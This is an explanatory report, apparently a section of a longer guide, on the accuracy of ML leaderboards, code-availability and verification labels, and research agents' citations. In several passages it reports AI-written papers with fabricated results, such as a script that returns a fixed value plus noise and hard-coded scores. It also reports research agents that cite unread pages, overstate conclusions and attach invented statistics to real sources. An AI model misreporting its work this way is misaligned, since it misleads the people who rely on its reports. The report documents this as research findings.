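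Errors also seem to cluster by paper. Timmer and colleagues analyse the experiment type only for results where a model got the other five fields right. With the list of names, Gemini 2.5 Pro had at least one such result in 37 of the 43 papers. Without the list, it had at least one in 25 papers. In the other 18, it gave no score with the right task, datasets and metric. A single misnamed dataset could cause this, because the name applies to every row of a table.

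The better models now rarely mistake a baseline for the proposed method. Among results that were otherwise correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 0.5% of baselines as the proposed method, compared with 10% for GPT-4o and 11% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 22% of proposed methods as variations. Papers can also be unclear about a method's role. In one of the 43 papers, a method is described as a baseline in the main text but labelled "Ours" in the results table.

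### How the marking affects the figures

MetaLead's test of whole leaderboards is stricter than it sounds, because the formula that Timmer and colleagues use also requires the right experiment type. A model could therefore find a leaderboard and still lose marks for labelling its proposed methods as variations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.46% with a list of names and 19.20% without. No whole number out of MetaLead's 283 leaderboards gives 49.46%, but both percentages fit a total of 651 combinations of leaderboard and experiment type, of which Gemini found 322 with the list. MetaLead also counts leaderboards with results from a single paper, whereas SciLead requires at least three papers. GPT-4 Turbo found all 27 of SciLead's leaderboards when it had the full list of names, but it filled in only 52% of their results correctly.

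Exact matching also counts harmless differences in wording as errors. Some models wrote "CoNLL-2003 English" for both the training and the test dataset, while others added "(test)" to the second. A person would accept either, but at most one matches the answer key. Timmer and colleagues had a model convert names to standard ones before marking, which should have removed some of these mismatches, but they don't report how many remained. The share of entries that would mislead a reader is probably lower than the 53% that failed with a list of names, and perhaps much lower than the 76% that failed without one. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) recommends giving credit for partial matches when models can choose their own names.

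Averaging can change a result just as much. When Timmer, Wan and Hou repeated one of Şahinuç and colleagues' experiments, recall was 47.5% if they calculated it for each paper and then took the average, but 34.9% if they pooled all the results. The difference arises when a model does worse on papers with many results. Suppose it finds both results in one paper and 10 of 40 in another. The average for the two papers is 62.5%, but the model has found only 12 of the 42 results, or 29%. MetaLead's figures are averages by paper, and its papers vary a lot in size, with a mean of 83 results and a median of 61. If Gemini did worse on the longer ones, fewer than 47% of all its tuples were right. (MetaLead also gives figures for AxCell, but one row of them is arithmetically impossible.)

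### Tests on newer models

Precision can be far higher on a site with a narrow subject and strict rules. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) describes a working leaderboard site for methods that learn from graphs, which are networks such as molecules or papers that cite each other. By 15 October 2026, the site's software had extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers. On ten papers that Ritzert annotated by hand, precision was 99.2% and recall was 63.9%.

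These models rarely miscopy digits. Ritzert had six of them extract results from ten papers and compared their values in pairs. Excluding the QM9 dataset, where the software at first mishandled the units, only 30 of 16,298 comparisons differed by more than rounding, and some of those differences came from assigning a number to the wrong row or column. Two models can agree and both be wrong, but Ritzert also checked one table of 26 results by hand, and every number the models recorded was correct. Three of the six models skipped the same nine rows, probably because they misclassified versions of a method as ablations.

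The site's high precision depends on rejecting doubtful results. For each dataset, the software gives the model the expected task, metric and split into training and test data, and drops any result that clearly doesn't fit. The software found 96% of the datasets on which the papers reported results before this check, but only 62% after it, so a result's presence on the site is much better evidence than its absence. Ritzert also removed rows already known to be incompatible before calculating the 99.2%, which may have excluded some correctly copied numbers that were on the wrong leaderboard, an error that was common in MetaLead. Ritzert acknowledges that results from different test procedures or metrics may still share a ranking, and that even people find compatibility hard to judge.

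The opposite pattern appears in physics, where numbers can be harder to extract than their descriptions. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5 could recover curves showing experimental limits on dark matter from 329 papers. Working as an agent, the model identified the type of interaction correctly in 99.7% of the papers where this was tested, but only 52.6% of the 272 curves eligible for the full comparison matched the reference in both their values and the range they covered. Recovering a curve requires extracting many points, unlike copying a printed number. MetaLead left out results that appear only in graphs, so its finding that the number is usually right applies to numbers in text and tables.

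More elaborate software isn't always more accurate. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation*, a fixed sequence of steps with the same model got 20.9% of the curves right, far fewer than the agent. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) compared a direct request with two more complicated methods on 90 papers about intercropping (growing crops together). The direct request did best with all six models tested. Part of its lead may come from counting runs where a complicated method produced nothing as failures, but the complicated methods had no consistent advantage on the papers where all three produced something. Ritzert, however, found a single request for all results less reliable than a sequence of steps. Readers therefore can't reliably judge a site's error rate from a description of its software unless the site has also tested that software on papers like the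 ones it covers.

### Two entries compared with their papers

Şahinuç and colleagues give an example of Papers with Code misreporting a 2018 paper by Yingwei Xin and others. The paper reports a score of 95.29 on the CoNLL-2000 benchmark for text chunking, the task of dividing sentences into phrases. Papers with Code listed this result under Penn Treebank, which the paper used for a different task, labelling parts of speech. The site also lacked the paper's results for German, Spanish and Dutch.

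The confusion is understandable because the sentences in CoNLL-2000 come from the Penn Treebank's newspaper text, but it could still mislead an agent. SciLead includes two other methods that score 95.41 and 96.13 on CoNLL-2000, so Xin's method would rank below both on the right leaderboard. On a Penn Treebank leaderboard for chunking, it might rank first only because the other methods aren't listed there. Şahinuç and colleagues don't say whether a person or a program made the entry, and Papers with Code relied on both.

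Their own record of the paper may also contain an error. It lists the part-of-speech result, 97.58, as an F1 score, but their sample entries for three other papers on the same task and dataset all list accuracy. Either Xin and colleagues used a different metric or the hand-made record is wrong.

The other entry, HyperAI's *Scientific Results Extraction On Nlp Tdms Exp* leaderboard, has one row for each of two extraction systems, AxCell and TDMS-IE. All six of AxCell's figures, including the 25.8, match those Kardas and colleagues published. But HyperAI omits the condition that the test covered only papers with LaTeX source, so the 25.8 appears to apply to the whole test set.

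HyperAI's TDMS-IE row lists a micro F1 of 7.5 and cites Hou and colleagues' paper, which reported 11.8. Kardas and colleagues calculated the 7.5 a year later from Hou and colleagues' published predictions, using only the papers with LaTeX source. HyperAI also swaps the macro precision and recall. The same swap appears on the *TDMS-IE* page on Papers With Code 2, which republishes the Papers with Code archive, so the swap probably comes from the archive.

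| Figures for TDMS-IE | Micro F1 | Macro precision | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, their own test set | 11.8 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| Kardas and colleagues, papers with LaTeX source | 7.5 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| HyperAI | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Papers With Code 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8.6 |

Both 7.5 and 11.8 are correct for the papers they cover. An agent comparing TDMS-IE with AxCell should use 7.5, because it covers the same papers as AxCell's 25.8. Kardas and colleagues point out that even this comparison isn't quite fair, since TDMS-IE had to work from PDFs. An agent reporting what Hou and colleagues found should use 11.8. If it relied on HyperAI's row, it would attribute to Hou and colleagues a figure that Kardas and colleagues calculated. Looking for HyperAI's numbers in the AxCell paper wouldn't reveal any of this, because all twelve appear there.

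Papers With Code 2 handles the lost condition better, naming the benchmark "NLP-TDMS (Exp, arXiv only)". But it dates the 7.5 result to June 2019, when Hou and colleagues' paper came out, and files it under information retrieval, which usually means searching for documents.

An agent can miss this condition even when it goes to the original paper. Authors often typeset the word "LaTeX" as a logo. A program that extracts plain text from Kardas and colleagues' paper on ar5iv, a site that converts papers to web pages, can drop the logo. The test then appears to cover papers "for which source code is available", which a machine-learning researcher would take to mean that the authors had released their software.

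## What do "code available", "verified" and "state of the art" labels show?

Most status labels show less than readers assume. At four large AI conferences in 2025, only about 59% of the apparent code links in papers led to a repository with code for training or testing a model. "Verified" can mean that a test ran on a particular company's computers, that a number matches its source, or only that the model's developer submitted the number. "State of the art" means at most that a method has the best score among the results a site has collected.

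### Eight facts behind "code available"

A reader who sees "code available" next to a paper might take it to mean any of these:

1. The page has a link to code.
2. The link opens.
3. The repository contains code, and not just a description of the paper.
4. The paper's authors wrote the code.
5. The code runs.
6. The code does what the paper describes.
7. Running the code gives the number in the paper.
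8. Other people have obtained that number too.

A "code available" label doesn't guarantee usable code. The link can open on an empty repository, and even the authors' own code may no longer run because a library it needs has changed.

A missing code link is weak evidence against a result, because other people can also confirm the result without the authors' code. In 2019 Edward Raff reported on attempts to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) say in *Position* that 63.5% of the attempts succeeded, where success meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims. The success rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped.

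### Dead links and empty repositories

Hicsonmez and colleagues also looked for the code behind papers from five conferences between 2021 and 2025. A small language model picked the most likely code link in each PDF, a program tried to download the repository, and the model then examined the files. The table gives the 2025 results as shares of the papers they examined. CVPR and ICCV are computer-vision conferences, and the other three cover machine learning generally.

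| Conference | Likely code link | Repository downloaded | Training or test code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 68% | 54% | 44% | 26% |
| ICCV | 69% | 54% | 41% | 25% |
| ICLR | 88% | 68% | 53% | 23% |
| ICML | 82% | 58% | 44% | 16% |
| NeurIPS | 96% | 57% | 49% | 17% |

The NeurIPS row is the least reliable. In 2023, 684 NeurIPS PDFs contained no links, but only two contained none in 2024, probably because the PDFs now include the conference's checklist, which has its own links. The model may have mistaken some of those for code links. At the other four conferences, 24% of the links didn't yield a repository, and another 17% led to a repository with neither training nor test code. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes picked a link to somebody else's tool, but attribute most of the failures to unreachable links.

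They adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched a person's on 100 papers. They report that the remaining errors slightly overstate how much code exists. They didn't test the final instructions on a fresh sample, so the error rate on the other papers is uncertain. Some of the papers are theoretical and may not need code.

The last column matters because an agent that has the trained model can check a number by rerunning just the test. Otherwise, it has to train the model first, which may take more computing power than it has.

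Some authors link to a repository that promises the code later. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that repositories marked "code coming soon" are easy to find a year or more after publication, but they didn't count them. Stars, GitHub's version of likes, don't reliably show whether a repository contains code, because some repositories that only introduce a paper have thousands of them.

A link that works today may also stop working. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) audited 104 papers about using language models to confirm security flaws in software. On 8 August 2026, 59 of them (57%) had code or other materials that anyone could reach. Two more had seemed to have accessible materials, but their links had expired when the auditors tried to download the files. Both used a service that hosts code anonymously during peer review, and its links lapse after the review ends. A third anonymous repository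 opened, but its files were a copy of another project's benchmark.

People don't always agree on what counts as code. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), annotators found references to code in 39 of 500 articles, and a language model disagreed with them on six articles. In two, the annotators had recorded a web application and a dataset as code. In another, the repository contained only trained models. In the other three, the language model found code in supplementary files that the annotators had missed. A site's rate of "code available" labels therefore depends partly on how it defines code.

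None of these audits measured how often a site wrongly labels a repository as the authors' own, and nobody seems to have published that rate. The mistake is easy to make, since some GitHub repositories that mention a paper in their description are other people's reimplementations (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026, *SCICOQA*).

There is also little evidence about how much of the code runs. Of the 10,478 repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded for 2025, fewer than 5% had an open complaint about installing the code or reproducing the results. A repository that nobody has tried won't have complaints, so this doesn't show that the rest work.

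### Code that differs from the paper

Code can run without errors and still implement a different method from the one in the paper. To study this, Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 81 real mismatches from 67 papers. They searched 10,636 issues (public comments in which users report problems) in 1,890 GitHub repositories, along with 171 papers reporting attempts to reproduce earlier work. Models picked out candidates, and people discarded those that didn't fit the definition of a mismatch. GPT-5 then compared the remaining 124 with the papers and code, and the researchers kept only those it could confirm.

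The definition excludes ordinary bugs and settings that a user can change. In 53% of the cases, the code does something different from what the paper describes. In the rest, either the code includes an important step that the paper omits, or the paper describes a step that isn't in the code. In one example, the paper describes a part of a neural network that scales and shifts its input by learned amounts. The code restricts both amounts to between 0 and 1, which the paper doesn't mention. Anyone who built the method from the paper would get a different network from the one tested.

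These 81 cases can be used to test whether a model finds mismatches, but they don't show how common mismatches are, because users report only the ones they notice. When GPT-5 was given each paper and its code and asked to list the mismatches, it found 45.7% of the real ones, the best result among 21 models. It also found 71.3% of another 530 that Baumgärtner and Gurevych created by having GPT-5 alter code. The result for real cases may overstate GPT-5's ability, because the dataset leaves out any mismatch that GPT-5 couldn't confirm even when given a description of the problem.

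The better models were usually right when they reported a mismatch. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the mismatches that models reported in 12 language-processing papers but that weren't in their answer key. Of these, 81% of GPT-5's reports and 93% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct. A mismatch reported by one of these models deserves attention, but a report of no mismatches is only weak evidence that there are none. Newer models may miss fewer.

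Checking a whole implementation takes much more work than confirming that a repository exists. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether AI agents can replicate AI research, uses a handmade list of criteria for each paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych describe these lists as high-quality but expensive. A site that labels hundreds of thousands of papers couldn't plausibly make such a list for each one.

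### What sites mean by "verified"

On Hugging Face, anyone can propose a benchmark score for a model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a score gets a "verified" badge if it comes with a valid token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's rented computers with Inspect AI, a program for running evaluations. The badge is good evidence that someone ran the test, but the published rule doesn't require a second run or a tester independent of the model's developer.

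Hugging Face describes the badge more strongly elsewhere. Its guide for programmers defines the same field as whether someone has "independently verified" the result, and its *Community Evals* (2026) says the badges "prove that the results can be reproduced". A developer could apparently earn the badge under the rule by testing its own model once on Hugging Face's computers, without anyone else repeating the test. An agent that reads only the programmers' guide would probably overestimate what the badge means.

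Hugging Face's other badges are weaker. "Source" requires only a link to evaluation logs or an external page. "Community" marks a score that somebody has proposed but the model's owner hasn't yet accepted. Once the owner accepts it, the score no longer qualifies for that badge, even if nobody has rerun the test.

On Evaluation Cards, a site that displays evaluation results, "verified" means that an organisation submitted the result through its own Hugging Face account, according to the site's *Get a verified checkmark*. The mark helps rule out a number that a stranger made up, but it is almost the opposite of independent confirmation, because a developer's untested claim about its own model would also get it.

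CodeSOTA distinguishes verification from reproduction more explicitly. In August 2026, CodeSOTA (2026) labelled an entry in a contest for compact language models "source verified". According to the page, this means that the entry and its source passed the site's checks, not necessarily that an independent team reran the test. CodeSOTA records reproductions separately. Under its *Methodology* (2026), a result can't receive a verified badge unless it specifies the exact version of the code, the software environment, and the random seed or the settings used to generate answers. Results that lack any of these are labelled "claim-only". A result can get this label just because its records are incomplete, so the label doesn't show whether the number is wrong.

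SOTAVerified aims to provide stronger evidence, but it had very few reproductions at launch. Its founder, a machine-learning researcher at Meta, writes in *SOTAVerified the open verification layer for ML research* (uberdavid) that the site inherited records of 658,000 papers, 257,000 code links and 59,000 benchmark results from Papers with Code. Anyone can submit a reproduction with hardware details and run logs, and the paper's verification score updates immediately, so an agent can't assume that anyone besides the submitter has checked the logs behind a new score.

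uberdavid doesn't give a total for the reproductions but names two, both of which the founder ran on a single graphics card. The post suggests that agents could use the site to check whether a result reproduces before they spend computing time on it. With so few reproductions, the answer for almost any paper would have been that nobody had tried. An agent that treated such papers as failures, or searched only among verified ones, would exclude nearly all of the literature.

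In the largest recent attempt to fill this gap, Hugging Face and alphaXiv invited people in the summer of 2026 to try to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, each agent had to keep a logbook of its commands, outputs and results for each major claim. An automated judge then gave each claim a verdict, such as "verified", "falsified" or "toy" (tested at reduced scale). Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, has a digest of Abid's post on the results, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. According to the digest, participants examined 2,226 papers, of which 51% had at least one verified claim and only 12% (266) were fully reproduced. A site that labelled a paper "verified" after verifying one claim would therefore use the label about four times as often as a site that required every claim to be verified.

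Different teams got conflicting results on 242 of the papers. In a reply to ProCreations, who finished second, a commenter counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified for one agent and falsified for another. One was a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for values of a setting up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested exactly 2/3, found that the result failed there, and received "falsified". Another agent tested mostly smaller values, explained away a miss at 0.66, and received "verified". The commenter concludes that a verdict describes the logbook and not the paper, which seems right, because both verdicts can be fair assessments of the experiments but can't both be right about the claim as the paper states it.

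According to Hugging Face, the rules also let an agent substitute a similar open model and still receive credit for a full reproduction, when the paper's contribution wasn't the language model itself. That is a reasonable way to test whether a method works more generally, but it doesn't confirm the paper's exact score.

Some logbooks record almost no test of the paper. PipeSD is a method for running a language model more efficiently by splitting its work between a local device and the cloud. JIghomena's logbook in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 got 70% of ten maths problems right, which has no bearing on whether PipeSD is efficient. JIghomena expected only "toy" verdicts and stated that the test was a proxy, but a site that only counted logbooks would list PipeSD as having a reproduction.

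### Faithful copies of wrong results

Even if a site copies a number correctly and reports all the conditions attached to it, the paper may be wrong. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. Objective mistakes are those with a clear right answer, such as an incorrect formula or a table that contradicts the text. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers.

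Researchers reviewed 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The flags all came from 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so its precision on other papers could differ. To estimate recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

Most of the mistakes wouldn't affect a leaderboard. More than half concerned mathematics, and only 9.3% (about 0.4 flags per paper) concerned tables or figures. The reviewers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning they could change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. In one such case, a paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. A digest that accurately repeated the paper's figure would overstate the dataset's size by a factor of a hundred.

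A paper's description of its own data can also be misleading. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that the share of papers with public code fell markedly in 2025 at all five conferences. Their tables show a clear fall at ICCV, from 48% in 2023 to 41%, and falls of about two percentage points at CVPR and NeurIPS. But the share stayed at 53% at ICLR and rose slightly at ICML, from 44.1% to 44.4%. An agent that read only the text, or a digest of it, would overestimate the decline.

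Papers written by AI systems may also report results from experiments that never happened. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, examined 144 such papers, all with code. A coding agent extracted 6,978 claims about results, compared them with the code and ran the code where necessary. It confirmed 50.0% of the claims, couldn't check 28.8% and classed the other 21.2% as fabrications. The term covers any conflict between the paper and its data, code or results, including programming errors, and doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

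The table shows the results by source. AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS are automated research systems. The conference papers come from Agents4Science 2025, where AI systems were the main authors but people could help.

| Source | Claims confirmed | Claims nobody could check | Claims classed as fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 83% | 4% | 14% | 43% |
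| MLR-Agent (2025) | 42% | 7% | 51% | 50% |
| Conference, accepted papers | 20% | 69% | 12% | 59% |
| Conference, rejected papers | 30% | 17% | 54% | 81% |
| FARS (2026) | 98% | 2% | 0.4% | 10% |

The accepted papers had a much smaller share of fabricated claims than the rejected ones. But the agent couldn't check most of the claims in the accepted papers, and it confirmed a smaller share of them than in the rejected ones. "Code available" would have been a true label for all of these papers. FARS, the most recent system, did far better than the others, so the overall rate of 21.2% probably isn't a good guide to the newest systems. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS's stronger models and more elaborate design may explain its lead.

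Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that the agent, Claude Code, had reported in a sample of 30 papers, a precision of 98.6%. They didn't look for fabrications it had missed. But Chen and colleagues also tried a second agent, Codex, on the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270 of its 337 reports. Unless the two agents divided the results into claims very differently, Claude Code found at most about half of the fabrications in those papers. The true rate in these 144 papers is therefore probably higher than 21.2%.

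One of the conference papers shows why rerunning code isn't enough to verify a result. It reports a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of trials in which the system reaches its goal. But the evaluation script adds random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of measuring that share. Anyone who ran the script would get roughly the published number, and a site that checked only for a matching score could label the result as reproduced.

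### What "state of the art" depends on

A leaderboard site can pick the best method only from the results it has indexed, which may be few. CodeSOTA's *How it works* lists 1,519 indexed results on 146 datasets, or about ten per dataset. The same page lists 9,327 benchmarks in the Papers with Code data that the site started from. CodeSOTA also leaves claim-only results out of its state-of-the-art lines, so a better method with an unrecorded random seed wouldn't count. This sensibly favours well-documented results, but it means that the method labelled "state of the art" may not be the best one published.

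The meaning of a "state of the art" label also depends on the metric. Wizwand's *SOTA Verification benchmarks and papers with code* lists a "SOTA method" for each dataset under the task "Verification". For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the method is CRV, with a score of 70.17 from 11 results. Leading models score above 94% on GSM8K, according to Hugging Face, but that figure is the share of problems a model solves, while Wizwand's metric measures how well a method separates correct from incorrect cases. An agent that kept the dataset and score but dropped the task and metric could badly underestimate what models can do. Wizwand's page also includes a Bitcoin simulation, scored in milliseconds, apparently because it also involves a process called verification.

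Two scores with the same dataset and metric may have been obtained under different conditions. In Hugging Face's example of a leaderboard entry, a model scores 20.90 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with the note "no-tools". This presumably means the model had to answer without aids such as web search. Those aids would make the test easier, but the notes field is optional, so scores obtained with and without them could appear side by side with no sign of the difference.

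Researchers can also raise a score in ways that readers don't see. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe teams that combine several models' answers, or run a model on altered copies of each input, to reach the top of a benchmark. Some barely mention this in the paper and leave it out of the published code. Others choose the best of several training runs, or stop training when the score on the test set peaks. Hicsonmez and colleagues base their account on their own experience and don't estimate how common these practices are. When a team does this, the leaderboard compares its method's best result with the normal performance of other methods.

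A paper's claim to be state of the art depends on its baselines. Suppose a new method scores 84, and the authors copy the older method's score of 82 from an earlier paper. If the new method used twice as much training data, the older one might have scored 85 with the same data. In that case, both published scores would be correct, but the leaderboard would rank the methods in the wrong order for anyone choosing between them. In some papers, the comparison was never run. One of the AI-written papers that Chen and colleagues examined claims a 15–30% improvement over its baselines on real datasets, but its repository contains no such experiment, and the scores are typed into the script.

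## What do research agents do with the pages they find?

Research agents often cite pages they haven't opened and make stronger claims than the cited pages justify. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that one leading model opened only 19% of the pages it cited on questions about AI research. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models and found that the cited pages supported 39% to 77% of their claims, depending on the model.

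These errors add to the sites' own errors. Both studies check an agent's claims against the pages it cites, so an agent that accurately repeated a wrong leaderboard entry would usually pass.

An agent typically handles a page in four steps. It gets a short excerpt from a search tool, may open the page, takes notes, and writes a claim that cites the page. The excerpt may leave out an important condition, and software that converts the page to text may garble a table. The agent may attribute a number to the wrong source in its notes. When it writes the claim, it may drop a hedge that was still in its notes.

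### Citing from search excerpts

Singha Roy and colleagues gave seven systems 125 research questions from four collections. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, worked almost entirely from excerpts that the search tool had cut to a median of 585 characters, about the length of a short summary on Paper Espresso. An agent that cites a paper after reading only such an excerpt may know no more about it than someone who read a digest, even though the citation points to the primary source.

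On the 65 questions about AI research, Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 opened 2% and 1% of the pages they cited, but those figures may be misleading because their search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of each page the models had already received.

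Opening a page doesn't guarantee that the agent reads it, either. QUEST, an open-source research agent, opened 74% of the pages it cited on the same questions. But a second model reads each page for QUEST and passes on only a short summary and the extracts that fit QUEST's stated goal. If the goal is to find a method's best score, the extracts may leave out the sentence saying that the score applies only to English.

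### Mistakes in the notes

Many research agents consist of several agents that pass text to one another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three such open-source systems on 20 research questions. In each system, one component condenses the pages that a search finds, another writes notes, and a lead agent assembles the final report.

Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences that needed a citation and compared each one with the text the agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if that text didn't fully support it, if its citations were missing or incomplete, or if it relied on information that had no citation of its own. The table shows the share of sentences with a mistake. A dash means the study gives no figure for that step.

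| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all the pages from one search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Summarising one page at a time was the safest step. MS-Agent achieved its 0.9% with GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in the system, so summarising single pages doesn't seem to need a strong model. Most problems began when an agent had to combine pages, as it must to compare results from several papers.

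The test behind the 0.9% figure checked only what the summaries contained, not what they left out. MS-Agent's summariser also received at most 50,000 characters of each page, roughly the length of a twelve-page paper, so its summary of a longer paper couldn't have included conditions that appear only in the appendix.

In AI-Q's notes, 79% of the mistakes, or about 56% of all the sampled sentences, were statements that the agent's material didn't fully support. But AI-Q used a small model for its notes and GPT-5.2 for the final report, so a stronger model might write much better notes.

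Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in the final reports to the agents that introduced them. The lead agent was responsible for 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the lead agent's errors were citation mistakes, which make a claim harder to check but don't make it false. In TrajectoryKit, which ran entirely on a small model, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements. The lead agent often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

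The tracing probably understates how many errors began in the notes, because it works back from the final report and stops at the first mistake it reaches. If a note-writer invented a claim and the lead agent then dropped the claim's citation, the method would attribute the error only to the lead agent.

In one AI-Q run, an invented claim became harder to spot as it moved through the system. The note-writer described a way to schedule changes in the size of a computing cluster and gave commands for doing so, citing real documentation that doesn't contain those commands. The lead agent condensed this into a vague recommendation and kept the citation. Comparing the final sentence with the notes would not have revealed the error.

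GPT-5 mini did the judging in this study, and its labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. The test also left out table cells, so it doesn't measure errors in the step that matters most with leaderboards, which is copying a number from a table along with the meaning of its row and column.

In a trial on 50 questions, the share of AI-Q's claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% when the lead agent received original excerpts instead of notes. An instruction not to use uncited information did about as well. But each figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so chance may account for some of the gain.

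### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Even an agent with accurate notes may overstate what they show. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing: drawing a conclusion that some of the evidence supports, but that is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify as a whole.

To measure it, they had GPT-5 mini extract each report's main conclusions, typically four to eight. For every conclusion, the model went through each cited document twice, once for supporting evidence and once for anything that contradicted or limited the conclusion. It then grouped the evidence by topic, and GPT-5 scored the conclusion:

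- 1: it can stand as written
- 2: it needs a minor caveat
- 3: an important condition is missing
- 4: it needs substantial narrowing
- 5: it needs replacing

The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more, next to the share of cited pages that each system opened. The ranges cover the four question collections.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 16–30% |
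| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 9–19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 0.2–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 1–4% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 0–0.5% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 29–74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | unknown |

One task was to compare LIMO and s1, two papers on training models to reason. Luna wrote that LIMO appeared stronger across a broad range of benchmarks, and that claim scored 4. When Luna had the full text of the documents it had cited, it added that the two papers' models had been evaluated differently, so their scores weren't a controlled comparison. That version scored 1. An agent comparing two rows of a leaderboard could easily make the first claim, because a row rarely shows how the test was run.

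Research agents can quote scores accurately and still draw false conclusions. QUEST correctly quoted several scores for one type of model that handles both text and images, then claimed that this type outperformed all previously reported models. The documents it cited contradicted this on several of the benchmarks it listed.

The percentages depend on the judge. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5's scores were within one point of the first researcher's on 93% of the claims, but of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, that researcher scored only 62% at 3 or more.

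GPT-5's scores also seem to exaggerate the differences between systems. The researcher's average scores were 1.96 for Luna, 2.16 for DR Tulu and 2.71 for Gemini, while GPT-5's were 1.71, 2.60 and 3.04. The order is the same, but the gap between Luna and Gemini is nearly twice as wide in GPT-5's scores. GPT-5 may favour Luna's way of writing because both are OpenAI models, though 73 claims are too few to tell. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, ranked the three systems in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

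Gemini's reports might also score badly because they cite more documents (31–49 on average, compared with 9–15 for Luna's), which gives the judge more contrary evidence to consider. But among reports from the same system, those that cited more documents didn't score noticeably worse, so this probably isn't the main explanation.

Reading more seems to reduce smoothing, especially when the agent is also told to preserve conditions. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents the models had cited on 61 of the AI research questions. They also tried telling the models to state the setting of each result and mention disagreements. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

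| What the model had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write reports, then checked each citation individually. A program paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages, and checked whether each link worked. A model then judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

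For the 11 leading models, 94–100% of links worked and 81–96% of pages were on topic. The pages supported the claims citing them much less often, at 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 39% for GPT-5 Mini. For the three open models the figure was 24–51%, and most of their attempts didn't produce a report with valid citations.

Working links may be a fairly recent improvement. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten mostly older systems and found that 5–18% of their links didn't work. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page for 3–13% of all links, which suggests that most of those addresses never existed.

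The 39–77% is the share of claims that the judge found supported by the cited page, not the share that are true. The judge marked a claim wrong if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. A true claim with the wrong citation therefore counts as a failure. That rule is reasonable for an agent that needs to trace a number to its source, but the figure doesn't show how often the agent misinforms its reader.

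Two other rules may lower the figures. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation, including any that state the agent's own reasoning. When a sentence cites two pages, the judge checks it against each page separately, so both citations may fail if each page supports a different half of the sentence.

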